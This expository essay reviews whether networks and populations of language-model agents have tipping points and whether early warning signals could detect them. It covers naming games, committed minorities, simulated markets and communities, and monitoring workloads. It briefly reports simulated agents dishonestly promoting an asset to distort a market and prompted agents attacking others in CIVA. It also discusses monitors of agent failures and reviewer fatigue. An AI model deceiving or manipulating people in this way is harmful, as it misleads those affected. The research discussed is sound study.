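Sometimes the critical transition is the breakup of the network itself. If nodes fail at random, a large network keeps one giant connected component until the share of surviving nodes, p, falls to a critical value, and then only small clusters remain. In *Early warning signals for phase transitions in networks*, Goltsev and Dorogovtsev (2026) detect when a network is nearing this point by randomly choosing a fraction h of the nodes as "observers". They count the nodes that have a path to at least one observer, add a few more observers and count again. The susceptibility is the number of newly reached nodes per added observer.

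Far above the critical point, a new observer usually lands in the giant component, which the others have already reached. Far below it, the new observer reaches only a tiny cluster. Near the critical point there are many sizeable clusters without an observer, so each new one reaches many nodes. For a random network in which every node starts with three links, the critical share is one half, and close to it

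susceptibility ≈ 3/(4·√(h + 4(p − ½)²))

If one node in 1,000 is an observer, this gives 3.7 when 60 per cent of nodes survive, 7.2 at 55 per cent and 24 at 50 per cent.

In this basic case the giant component shrinks smoothly to nothing. The collapse becomes abrupt if enough nodes (more than a quarter in the three-link network) depend on a partner and fail when it does. The susceptibility still rises steeply before the collapse, but it stays finite as a fragmented network approaches sudden reconnection. The method would therefore be more useful for protecting a network than for predicting when one will form. The formulas also assume random failures, whereas an attacker might remove the best-connected nodes first.

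### Hidden links, changing links and shared shocks

Counting reachable nodes and calculating Moran's I both require knowing the links between nodes. Analysts often have to infer these links, which can make a warning disappear, as it did when researchers reconstructed the loans between Dutch banks from each bank's totals. An unmeasured node that influences two others can also make them look linked when they aren't. Spatial variance can be calculated without knowing the links.

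Even with a complete map, a rising correlation has several possible explanations. The table starts from the earlier example of two populations with r = 1 and k = 0.25. It changes one thing at a time, by just enough to raise the correlation from 0.20 to 0.71. Both variances are relative to the first row.

| Change | Correlation | Variance of each population | Autocorrelation (D = 1) | Spatial variance |
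|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 1 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Recovery rate falls to 0.1 | 0.71 | 7 | 0.85 | 2.5 |
| Coupling rises to 2.5 | 0.71 | 0.7 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Both populations receive extra shared shocks | 0.71 | 2.8 | 0.35 | 1 |

Stronger coupling is fairly easy to rule out because it lowers the variance. Shared shocks, such as bad weather or a news story that reaches every trader, are harder to rule out because they raise both the correlation and each population's variance. Here they leave the spatial variance unchanged only because they hit both populations equally. If some nodes are more exposed than others, the same shocks raise the spatial variance too.

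The autocorrelation separates the cases best, so repeated measurements, when possible, are better than a single snapshot. Clarke and colleagues compute a spatial version from two snapshots taken a short time apart, which needs much less data than a long record. This version would still be misleading if the shared shocks persisted from one snapshot to the next.

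## Do populations of AI agents have tipping points?

AI agents that read one another's output also form a network, and researchers can rerun a simulated one as often as they like. In most studies, the control parameter is the size of the committed minority, the share of agents that stick to one option whatever the others do.

### The naming game

The standard model of a changing convention, the naming game, needs no AI at all. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, study a version with two names, A and B. Each agent holds A, B or both, and every step has the same form:

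1. A randomly chosen speaker says a name it holds, picking at random if it holds both.
2. If the listener also holds that name, both agents drop the other one.
3. If the listener does not hold it, the listener adds it.

Everyone starts with B except a share p of committed agents, which always say A and never change. In the mean-field version, the population is so large and well mixed that only the shares matter. The share holding only B then changes as

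dn_B/dt = −n_A·n_B + n_AB² + n_AB·n_B − p·n_B

where n_A, n_B and n_AB are the shares of uncommitted agents that hold only A, only B or both. B loses agents that hear A from uncommitted speakers (the first term) or committed ones (the last), and has a net gain from agents that hold both names. A similar equation governs n_A.

For small p, these equations have a stable state in which most agents still use B, and an unstable state with fewer B users. The two meet and vanish at p = 9.79 per cent, which makes this a fold bifurcation, so theory predicts critical slowing down. The equations give these values, with time measured so that each agent speaks once per unit on average:

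| Committed share | Agents holding only B, stable state | Agents holding only B, unstable state | Recovery rate | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 38% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5% | 89% | 45% | 0.39 | 2.5 |
| 8% | 79% | 53% | 0.20 | 5.1 |
| 9% | 74% | 57% | 0.12 | 8.3 |
| 9.7% | 68% | 62% | 0.04 | 27 |
| 9.79% | 65% | 65% | 0 | – |

At the threshold, almost two thirds of the population still use only the old name, so a count of converts would give little warning of the transition. The recovery rate is more informative because it has already fallen by 61 per cent about halfway to the threshold, compared with 29 per cent in the simplest fold equation. Variance is harder to interpret. A population with no committed agents doesn't fluctuate at all, so some of the rise in variance would come from the disturbance that the committed agents create and not from slower recovery.

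In a finite population, a run of chance meetings can also overturn the old convention below the threshold. Xie and colleagues found that the average time to change over grows exponentially with population size below the threshold, but only logarithmically above it.

The fold also depends on how many agents are committed to the old name. According to *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks*, if their share exceeds a critical value, the new name gains support gradually, without a jump, as agents committed to it are added.

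### A quarter of the group

People seem to need a larger push. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) recruited 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. Randomly paired members saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it, gaining 10 cents if the names matched and losing 10 cents if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the experimenters began to insist on another.

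The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent. In the five groups with minorities below 25 per cent, an average of only 6 per cent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. Minorities of 25 to 27 per cent converted 72 to 100 per cent of the other participants. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the minority that failed.

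Centola and colleagues explain the higher threshold in *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). Their simulated agents use whichever name they heard most often in their last 12 interactions as a listener. This rule predicted about 80 per cent of the participants' choices. An agent therefore switches to a new name when it fills at least seven of the agent's 12 memories. If 15 per cent of the population uses the new name and everyone else still uses the old one, this happens only 0.07 per cent of the time. At 25 per cent it happens 1.4 per cent of the time, about 20 times as often, and each agent that switches makes the next switch more likely. In large populations the threshold is 24.2 per cent.

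The threshold depends on the agents' memory and preferences. In the same model, it rises to 40 per cent if agents remember 100 interactions and falls below 10 per cent if they like the new name twice as much as the old one. Ten groups are also too few to tell a jump from a steep but continuous rise somewhere between 21 and 25 per cent.

### Conventions among language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli replaced the people with language models. In most runs, 24 copies of one model played in random pairs, each choosing one of ten letters. A match earned 100 points and a mismatch lost 50. Each agent's prompt included its last five interactions and its score, but didn't mention a wider population.

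All four models tested settled on shared conventions, three of them within about 15 rounds, and populations of up to 200 agents also agreed. After its first interaction, a Llama 3.1 agent almost always kept a name that had matched its partner's and switched if it hadn't. But the agents did not treat the names equally. After two mismatches in which it had played M and then Q, an agent chose M next 85 per cent of the time. After two mismatches in which it had played Q and then M, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Small asymmetries like this accumulated until all 40 populations had settled on M, although a single agent with no history had no significant preference.

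Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents to populations that had already agreed on one of two names. These are the smallest numbers that overturned each convention:

| Model | Population | To overturn the favoured name | To overturn the other name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
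| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured name on their own, so that convention was never stable. In the other three models, both conventions persisted when left alone, as a tipping point between them requires.

The exact percentages are less reliable. With 24 agents, they can only change in steps of about 4 points. The Llama 3 figures come from three runs in which the agents had a shorter memory, and even if all three populations flipped, the true chance of flipping could be as low as 29 per cent. The other models had ten runs and a limit of 30 rounds, so a population that took longer to flip would have counted as a failure.

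Newer models vary just as much. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested 12 models and could estimate a threshold for seven. Two tipped with a minority of 20 per cent, and five needed at least 30 per cent. In two other models, no minority the researchers tried overturned the convention, and two more never formed a convention. The benchmark counts all seven thresholds as outside the human range of 21 to 25 per cent, but in a population of 24 the difference between 20 and 21 per cent is less than one agent.

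The benchmark also shows how a prompt can produce an apparent convention. In five models, the agents matched in all of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list, so they had nothing to negotiate. When each agent saw the list in its own order, agreement took 75 to 129 interactions, but the populations still converged on the same name. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists, and they also got biased conventions with reworded prompts and random strings. The finding that conventions form therefore looks robust, but the threshold for overturning one seems to depend heavily on how strongly the model favors the particular names.

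### Larger groups become more predictable

Population size also changes the outcome. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded each model's probability of choosing each of two words in all 1,365 possible states of a five-interaction memory. Simulated agents then drew their choices from these stored probabilities, which made large populations practical to simulate.

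In small populations, an early lead gained by chance could make either word win. Larger populations chose the favoured word more often, and above a certain size they chose it every time they reached agreement. That size ranged from two agents, for one pair of words with Llama 3.1, to about 10,000 for another pair with Qwen.

This size threshold is not a tipping point in the sense used here, because adding agents can make the outcome certain by averaging out early luck, without any stable state disappearing. Flint and colleagues tested stability separately by calculating whether a small deviation from each consensus would grow or shrink in an infinite population. Sometimes only consensus on the favoured word was stable, and sometimes consensus on either word was. When both are stable, *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out, a large population may still never reach the second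 equilibrium from the usual starting conditions. A test that always starts from those conditions would miss it.

Size can also prevent agreement. For two pairs of words, large Llama populations often failed to reach a consensus and kept using a changing mixture of both words. Flint and colleagues also cite earlier work in which agents that could see everyone's choices failed to agree once the group exceeded a certain size.

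### Testing for two stable states

The best evidence for a true tipping point comes from De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They showed an agent the current opinions of all the others, on a choice such as cats or dogs, and asked which it supported. The agents had no memory, and a typical population had 50. Let m be the share supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second. For almost all combinations of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion followed

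P(m) = ½ · {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

where β is the strength of conformity and h is the model's own bias.

Each agent's response is smooth, however steep it is. A jump can occur only because each choice becomes part of what the other agents see. In a large population, m moves towards tanh[β(m + h)], and the recovery rate per round of updates is

r = 1 − β(1 − m²)

If β is less than 1, r is always positive and the population has one stable state. If β is greater than 1, there are two stable states as long as the bias is smaller than

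h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) · artanh √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2 this limit is 0.27. If such a population has no bias, its recovery rate is 0.83 when no agents are committed. The rate falls to zero, again at a fold, when there are about 19 committed agents for every 100 ordinary ones.

By this calculation, more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs had two stable states with Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent with a Gemini model and about 30 per cent with GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues checked the prediction by starting populations with 95 per cent of agents holding the opinion the model was biased against. The populations tended to keep that opinion for pairs where the formula predicted two stable states, and returned to the favoured opinion for the other pairs.

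The researchers also tested for hysteresis by gradually shifting from 30 committed agents on one side to 30 on the other and back again. The population switched at different points in the two directions. In a separate test with one pair of opinions, 50 ordinary agents kept their new opinion after the researchers removed the 35 committed agents that had changed it. With another pair, the population returned to its original opinion even after exposure to 225 committed agents. A steep response alone does not easily explain this difference.

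The sweep is weaker evidence than the removal test because it gave the population only 50 steps to settle at each value. A system with one stable state can also trace two different paths if conditions change faster than it can settle. The set-up was also artificial, because every agent saw every opinion and replied only with its choice. But stronger models may be more prone to this kind of tipping. De Marzo and colleagues found that more advanced models follow the majority more closely, and *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) found the same for larger models in naming games.

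Many other studies define the threshold by whether a population flips before the simulation ends. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) uses a rule-based model in which committed agents move around a network. In many settings, these agents always flip the population if given enough time, so a threshold measured in those settings depends partly on how long the simulation runs.

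More runs make the threshold estimate more precise but don't show whether it marks a tipping point. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses 200 runs for each share of committed agents and defines the threshold as the smallest share at which half the populations flip, but a gradual curve also has such a point. Repeating the test with larger populations would be more informative. If there is a true tipping point, the curve should steepen around a fixed share as population size increases, and below that share the time to flip should grow exponentially with population size.

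### A simulated market that collapses

In *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026), the threshold is not a fixed share. Agents exchange messages over a social network and trade in a shared market for 30 simulated days. In the main scenario, some agents promote an asset dishonestly to drive up demand. A run counts as a collapse if these agents' influence spreads widely and, on the same day, prices are severely distorted or trading becomes very difficult.

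| Agents in the society | Harmful share at which half the runs collapse | Number of harmful agents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% | About 5 |
| 2,000 | 2.2% | 44 |

Larger societies collapsed when a smaller share of their agents was harmful, although the total number of harmful agents needed was higher. Doubling the average number of network links lowered the threshold by 1.7 percentage points. Making agents more conformist barely changed the threshold, whereas conformity is central to De Marzo and colleagues' model.

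The probability of collapse rose steeply with the harmful share, but this could happen without a bifurcation. Zhang and colleagues give each run a severity score and count it as a collapse if the score reaches 1. Suppose the average score rises in proportion to the harmful share, reaches 1 at a share of 3 per cent and varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. The chance of collapse then climbs from 10 to 90 per cent between shares of 2.6 and 3.4 per cent, without any loss of stability. The observed transitions were wider, at 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points, and the severity score changed smoothly through them. With 12 runs per condition, an estimated collapse probability of 50 per cent also has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

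The outcome also depended on the type of manipulation. Two of the other three scenarios had steep transitions, one at a harmful share below 1 per cent and the other between 10 and 15 per cent. The fourth, in which agents faked trading volume, did not collapse at any share up to 12 per cent, and its worst run scored only 0.083.

WolfSociety also provides only indirect evidence about language models, because most of its agents follow fixed rules. When Zhang and colleagues removed the language models, the threshold still fell, from 4.75 per cent with 100 agents to 3 per cent with 1,000. The result looks more like a steep response in one simulated market than a tipping point of AI societies. A more direct test would be to remove the harmful agents after a collapse and see whether the market recovers.

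### Agents outside simulations

Researchers have much less evidence from agents that people have deployed for their own purposes. De Marzo and colleagues cite studies of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that found structures and statistical patterns typical of human networks. Researchers can't tell from those patterns whether the population has a second stable state. They would have to observe it under similar conditions after different histories, and they cannot restart Moltbook with a different majority.

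Deployed populations also mix models, and that mix is another control parameter. In the mixed-model naming games in *Who Is the Influencer?*, the stronger model's convention took over. Upgrading some agents could therefore have much the same effect as adding a committed minority, even if the number of agents stayed the same and nobody intended to change the population's conventions.

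## Have warning signals been found in populations of AI agents?

If some populations of language models have tipping points, they should recover more slowly from disturbances as they approach one. Only one published study seems to have looked for this slowing. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated community called CIVA and used prompts to change its agents' values. They reported that communities more prone to collapse recovered more slowly.

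### How CIVA works

In the main experiments, 25 copies of GPT-4o ("residents") share three factories that can together produce 25 units of resources a day. Each resident starts with seven to nine units and uses about one a day, so a resident that earned nothing would die after about a week. Every day, each resident reviews its situation and its memories of the last three days, exchanges messages with its neighbours, and acts. It can work, explore, do nothing, use resources to create a new resident, give resources away, propose merging two factories, or attack another resident. Attackers lose nothing if they fail, and if they succeed they kill the victim and take everything it had.

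A factory with capacity C and n workers produces

output = C / [1 + exp(−0.3·(n − 6))]

and its workers share this equally. Zhang and colleagues intended the rule to reward residents for gathering in sufficient numbers. But with these settings each worker's share falls whenever another joins, from 0.085C with five workers to 0.077C with ten. A fold requires positive feedback, and this rule alone does not supply it. Mergers might, because combining two equal factories with five workers each would raise every worker's share by about 80 per cent.

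The researchers "removed" a value by adding a few sentences to a resident's prompt. "Removed" is too mild a word for benevolence, since the prompt told residents to "act with indifference toward others' needs". This prompt cut GPT-4o's benevolence score from 5.5 to 1.2 on a questionnaire scored from 1 to 6. The prompts against power and tradition caused smaller drops, from 3.2 and 3.7 respectively to 1.1.

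To measure stability, Zhang and colleagues started communities with between 3 and 33 residents and gave each resident a 50 per cent chance of receiving the prompt. They then estimated the average daily change in population at each population size. This average crosses zero at a stable size, to which the population tends to return, and at a smaller unstable size, below which it tends to die out. The gap between the two sizes is roughly how many residents a settled community can lose before it is likely to collapse.

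They also computed the lag-1 autocorrelation, a, of the population's deviations from its average. If recovery is exponential, the recovery time is −1/ln a:

| Community | Gap, in residents | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Recovery time, in steps | Gap, relative to baseline | Recovery rate, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19.0 | 0.985 | 66 | 1 | 1 |
| Without benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 | 142 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
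| Without power | 11.2 | 0.989 | 90 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Without tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 | 23 | 1.13 | 2.8 |

Recovery is slower where the gap is smaller, as theory predicts, but the sizes of the changes agree less well. In the simplest fold equation, the recovery rate changes in proportion to the gap. Here, the rate nearly tripled without tradition, while the gap grew by only 13 per cent. Both measures come from the same experiments, so their matching order is not independent confirmation.

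### Is it really slower recovery?

Like the yeast fluctuation test, this experiment compares different populations rather than following one towards collapse. In a separate test, the researchers varied the share of residents who received a prompt from 0 to 100 per cent and saw some abrupt changes in long-run population. But they ran only three simulations at each setting and did not report autocorrelations.

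The recovery times are also suspiciously long. Runs lasted at most 50 or 100 steps and averaged 45.9 across the whole project, so a typical run ended before even the baseline community's recovery time had passed. Short runs alone would not explain the long recovery times, because subtracting each run's average lowers the autocorrelation. Even a random walk, which never recovers, would give a pooled autocorrelation of about 0.94 in runs of 50 steps and 0.97 in runs of 100, and three of the four CIVA values are higher than that.

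Different starting sizes could explain these autocorrelations if the researchers measured deviations from an average across runs. Suppose every population recovers in about 4.5 steps (a = 0.8) and fluctuates around its own level with a standard deviation of two residents. If those levels differ between runs with a standard deviation of 7, the pooled autocorrelation is 0.985, the same as in the baseline. If the standard deviation is 10.5, it is 0.993, the same as without benevolence. The actual starting sizes had a standard deviation of about 11.

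If the researchers instead subtracted each run's own average, trends could have a similar effect. A population that climbed steadily from 3 to 25 residents over 50 steps, with the same small fluctuations, would have an autocorrelation of about 0.98. Zhang and colleagues used only "stable" runs, meaning runs that did not collapse, but these could still include a long climb or decline. Excluding collapsed runs also makes the comparison less even, because fragile communities presumably lost more of the runs that started small, leaving a different mix of starting sizes.

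The problem with the simple interpretation is clearest in the result without tradition. A recovery time of 23 steps implies an autocorrelation of about 0.7 after eight steps and 0.65 after ten, but the measured curve turned negative around that point.

I think the gaps are tentative evidence that indifferent residents make this community fragile, and the autocorrelations are very weak evidence of critical slowing down. Zhang and colleagues call their use of these concepts an empirical diagnostic, not a mathematical proof. A better analysis would discard the initial climb, then subtract from each run the same-day average of runs with the same starting size. Researchers could also remove a few residents from a settled community and measure how long it takes to regrow.

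### A peak caused by shared bias

Fluctuations can also look like a warning when agents barely influence one another. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) placed copies of a small language model on a square grid, each holding the answer "yes" or "no". At each step, one agent was shown its four neighbours' answers and asked which answer it would like to have. The control parameter was the sampling temperature, which sets how random a model's choices are.

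The physicist's reference case is the Ising model, in which each site on a grid tends to align with its neighbours. At its critical temperature, fluctuations in the average state peak, and the peak grows with the width of the grid raised to the power 1.75. All three language models had a peak too:

| Model | Temperature at the peak | Growth exponent | Influence of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 mini | About 0.2 | 1.75 | Almost none |
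| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4–0.5 | 1.02 | Weak |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0–1.2 | 2.01 | Weak and uncertain |

Phi-4 mini matches the Ising exponent, but De Nobili considers this a coincidence because its agents almost ignored their neighbours. To separate influence from bias, the study fits

ln[P(yes)/P(no)] = 2(h + J·k)

where k is the number of neighbours answering "yes" minus the number answering "no", J is their influence, and h is the model's own bias. Influence was strongest in Llama at the lowest temperature, with J about 0.35 and h about 2.8. Even there, the formula gives an agent surrounded by four "no" answers a 94 per cent chance of saying "yes".

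The variance can rise when a shared bias weakens, even if agents don't interact. Without interaction (J = 0), the variance of the average answer is proportional to 1 − tanh²(h). Agents with a strong bias nearly all give the same answer, so the average hardly moves. As the temperature rises and h falls from 2.7 to zero, the variance grows 56-fold, although no stable state has weakened. Autocorrelation would help distinguish this case from a loss of stability. If agents ignore one another and answer afresh when their turn comes, the autocorrelation over one full round of updates stays at about 0.37 whatever the bias. De Nobili leaves measurements of autocorrelation time to future work, so the study does not test for critical slowing down.

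Independent agents do not explain why the peaks grew with the grid, however. For Mistral, I suspect the way the runs were combined. De Nobili swapped the labels "yes" and "no" in half the runs to cancel the bias, then pooled both halves. On a 20-by-20 grid, Mistral's average state was about 1 with one labelling and −0.5 with the other. The fluctuation measure multiplies the variance in the strength of alignment by the number of agents and divides by the temperature. On the largest grid, the difference between the two halves alone would contribute about

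1,225 × 0.25² / 1.2 = 64

compared with a reported peak of about 80. As may have happened in CIVA, lasting differences between runs would then have passed for fluctuations within them.

Flint and colleagues found that interaction can amplify agents' individual biases, create new ones or override them, so analysts cannot correct for bias by measuring it in one agent and subtracting it. Comparing runs of the same population with and without communication would be safer.

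### Recovery, influence and other uses of "early warning"

*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring a recovery rate. Its agents exchanged messages over a network, and their disagreement decayed exponentially at a rate closely related to the network's structure. But this rate measures how quickly differences between agents shrink. As with the two linked populations, a strongly connected group could settle its disagreements quickly even as its shared opinion was losing stability.

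The network seems to matter less for which opinion wins. Yazici and colleagues found that the winning opinion depended mainly on the subject and the agents' biases, and *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that a standard measure of connectivity did not explain the outcome in simulations with 10,000 agents. Deployed agents may influence one another even less. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that agents on Moltbook interact a great deal but hardly adapt to one another. If so, fluctuations on Moltbook would mostly reflect the agents' models and prompts, and generic indicators would reveal little about collective stability.

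Slowing may also appear as group size increases, because large groups of agents that see everyone's opinions can fail to agree. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes this failure to perception, because an agent responds less steeply to a weak majority when the list of opinions is longer. By De Marzo and colleagues' formula, the recovery rate of an unbiased population reaches zero at β = 1, where conformity becomes too weak to sustain consensus. Slowing should therefore be measurable there, even though the cause is a limit on perception.

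*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) subjected groups of people and groups of language models to one to three shocks that destroyed part of a shared resource. People maintained cooperation better than the models in every setting, and the models coped much better when they could communicate. The study measured resilience to fairly large shocks, but not whether recovery slows as a threshold approaches. *RAGEN* (2025) uses "early warning signals" in a different sense, to mean changes in the spread of rewards and the randomness of outputs before a single agent's training collapses.

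### Error rates for neighbouring problems

No published study seems to give a false-alarm or missed-detection rate for critical transitions in a population of AI agents. The nearest figures concern single agents that fail at a task. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, trained a monitor on records of past runs and set its threshold to allow false alarms in about 10 per cent of successful runs. On four benchmarks, it caught 56 to 93 per cent of failed runs. *AgentForesight* (2026) monitors teams of agents step by step, but it too is meant to catch task errors rather than instability in a population.

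These monitors learn from labelled failures and do not rely on critical slowing down, but the way researchers test them is still useful. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied language models that get stuck repeating themselves until they run out of space. A rule based only on response length separated these failures from healthy responses almost perfectly, but it raised an alarm only at the very end. The researchers therefore set each monitor's threshold on separate data and counted an alarm as a warning only if it came before the repetition started. By that standard, their trained monitors warned before most failures in two models but not in a third.

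Run length can also mislead in groups of agents. Developer JEONSEWON's blog post *I spent a month trying to predict multi-agent AI failures. It failed* reports that a signal fixed in advance predicted failure no better than chance and mostly tracked run length.

### A test that would give an error rate

A test for populations needs runs that approach a known tipping point and otherwise similar runs that do not. De Marzo and colleagues' opinion pairs could supply both, since only some of them give the population two stable states. Researchers could proceed as follows:

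1. **Collapsing runs.** Start 50 agents in the state that will disappear, then slowly add committed agents until the population passes its tipping point.
2. **Control runs.** Include populations with a fixed number of committed agents, populations with one stable state that receive the same additions, and agents that cannot see one another while the sampling temperature rises. The last group tests for false alarms from shared bias.
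3. **A fixed threshold.** Use one batch of controls to choose a threshold that at most 5 per cent of them cross at any time during the run. Then fix the threshold, indicator and window, and test them on new opinion pairs.
4. **A fixed onset.** Define the start of the transition in advance, for example as the moment when support for the old opinion falls below the calculated unstable state. An alarm after that counts as a missed detection.
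5. **Simple rivals.** Compare the indicator with a count of converts, a rule based only on elapsed time, and random alarms, all with the same false-alarm rate. Vary how quickly committed agents join, so that elapsed time does not give the answer away.

Some control runs with a fixed number of committed agents may flip by chance. Researchers should decide beforehand how to score these noise-induced transitions and report them separately. If the indicator raised an alarm in such a run, discarding the run afterwards would make the indicator look more accurate than it is, and counting it as a success would repeat the prosecutor's fallacy.

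If the indicator raised ten alarms in 200 new control runs, its estimated false-alarm rate would be 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 9 per cent. If it detected 70 of 100 collapses, the interval for its detection rate would be about 60 to 79 per cent. Setting the threshold would take another 200 runs, for a total of 500. At 100 rounds each, these runs would require 2.5 million short answers, about twice the number of requests in the CIVA project and far fewer than the roughly one billion in the lattice study. The version of WolfSociety without language models would take even less computation, but nobody has shown that its collapses are critical transitions.

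The resulting error rates would apply to those models, prompts and rates of change. The number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varies so much between models that researchers would have to repeat the test with several models before using the same threshold on a new population.

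## How much data would a warning at machine speed need?

Researchers can rerun a simulated population of agents hundreds of times, but someone monitoring a deployed population has only one record. The precision of a warning depends mainly on how many recovery times that record covers before conditions change. Even a system that logs a million events a second may pass through very few recovery times in that period.

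### Telling 0.90 from 0.95

When a monitor estimates a lag-1 autocorrelation a from n evenly spaced measurements, the standard error is approximately

√((1 − a²)/n)

Suppose that a is 0.90 in an early window and 0.95 in a later window of the same length. The standard error of the difference is √((0.19 + 0.0975)/n). For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise at the two-sided 5 per cent level, the difference must be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power). This gives

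n = 2.8² × 0.2875 / 0.05² ≈ 900

At a = 0.90, one recovery time lasts 9.5 measurements, so each window covers about 95 recovery times at the starting value. In clock time:

| Recovery time | Length of each window |
|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | About 0.1 seconds |
| 1 second | About a minute and a half |
| 1 day | About three months |

This warning comes late because the recovery rate has roughly halved by the time a reaches 0.95, and near a fold that means the system has covered three quarters of the distance to the tipping point. Detecting a 20 per cent fall in the recovery rate, when 64 per cent of the distance remains, would require about 780 recovery times in each window.

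Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes cite guidelines of at least 30 to 50 observations per window. That may be enough to compute an autocorrelation, but with 50 observations the chance of detecting a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 is only about 10 per cent.

### Why faster sampling adds little

More frequent measurements increase n, but they also make neighbouring measurements more alike, which shrinks the difference that the monitor has to detect. This table uses the same fall in the recovery rate throughout:

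| Measurements per recovery time | Autocorrelation, before and after | Measurements per window | Recovery times per window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 and 0.61 | 190 | 190 |
| 2 | 0.61 and 0.78 | 250 | 130 |
| 9.5 | 0.90 and 0.95 | 900 | 95 |
| 95 | 0.990 and 0.995 | 8,500 | 89 |

Taking about ten measurements per recovery time instead of one halves the wait. Another tenfold increase shortens it by only 6 per cent, and no sampling rate brings it below about 89 recovery times.

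A lake experiment reanalysed by Batt, Eason and Garmestani (2019) in *Time scale of resilience loss* fits this pattern. They examined data from the 2015 enrichment of Peter Lake at resolutions from five minutes to two days. The gap in autocorrelation between Peter Lake and its reference lake rose sharply at about the same time at every resolution, even the coarsest, where a 28-day window contained only 14 readings. However, one lake cannot show how often an estimate from 14 readings would fail. Batt and colleagues also warn that sampling too finely can add noise from unrelated processes.

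A population of agents recovers over rounds of interaction. De Marzo and colleagues' formula gives a recovery time of about 1.2 rounds for an unbiased population with conformity β = 2 and no committed agents, so a window would take about 110 rounds. This would last 18 minutes if the agents update every ten seconds and four and a half days if they update once an hour, however fast the underlying model runs.

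### Ten false alarms a minute

A company might monitor a thousand streams, such as separate markets or teams of agents, and check each one every minute. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per check, it would get about 10 false alarms a minute, or 14,400 a day. If each took one person five minutes to investigate, about 50 people would have to be working on them at any time. Overlapping windows don't change this average, but they bunch the alarms together, because a stream that crosses the threshold by chance will often still be above it a minute later.

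*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, describes how repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. It recommends setting a maximum workload per reviewer and pausing low-priority agents when the queue exceeds it. It also suggests slipping known failures into the queue to check that reviewers still catch them.

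A stricter threshold reduces the workload but requires more data. To limit false alarms to one a day across the thousand streams, the company would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 1.4 million per check. By the same approximation, each window would need about 3,700 measurements, or 390 recovery times. The approximation is least reliable for such rare events, so simulations would be better for setting the threshold. The share of alarms that are correct would still depend on the base rate.

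Pooling the streams would help if they were independent replicates, like the yeast cultures. But a thousand agents that influence one another form a single population, so recording each of them doesn't provide a thousand independent measurements of that population's recovery.

### What a monitor would have to record

Timestamps need to be synchronised as well as precise. Suppose the agents' opinions move together, but their clocks are scattered evenly over one sampling interval. Averaging their reports blurs the population's state over that interval, and a true autocorrelation of 0.90 is measured as 0.93. If the clocks gradually drifted apart, the measured autocorrelation would rise by more than half the amount the monitor was designed to detect, with no change in stability.

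Agent identities show whether a thousand messages came from a thousand agents or from one, which affects estimates of the size of a committed minority. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook.

A record of interactions helps analysts separate influence from shared bias, and link-based network indicators depend on it. The record should include what agents read, because a post may change an agent's opinion even if the agent never replies.

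The monitor also needs a log of model versions and outside shocks, such as news stories, service failures and changes to tools. *Auditable Agents* (2026) notes that many failures in deployed agent systems come from changing tools and external services. Without the log, an analyst could mistake the effects of these changes for a loss of stability.

### When an update breaks the baseline

An update can produce exactly the signal that a monitor is looking for. Suppose that the autocorrelation is 0.90 and an update halfway through a window shifts the population's average opinion by two standard deviations. The shift adds as much variance as the ordinary fluctuations, and its own autocorrelation is almost 1. The measured value is therefore about

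(0.90 + 1)/2 = 0.95

An analyst who knows when the update happened can subtract a separate average for each version, but the population may also recover at a different rate after the update. If an update lowers β from 2 to 1.5 in De Marzo and colleagues' formula, the recovery rate falls from 0.83 to 0.61 per round. The population is then less stable, but it isn't necessarily moving closer to a tipping point, and the old baseline no longer applies.

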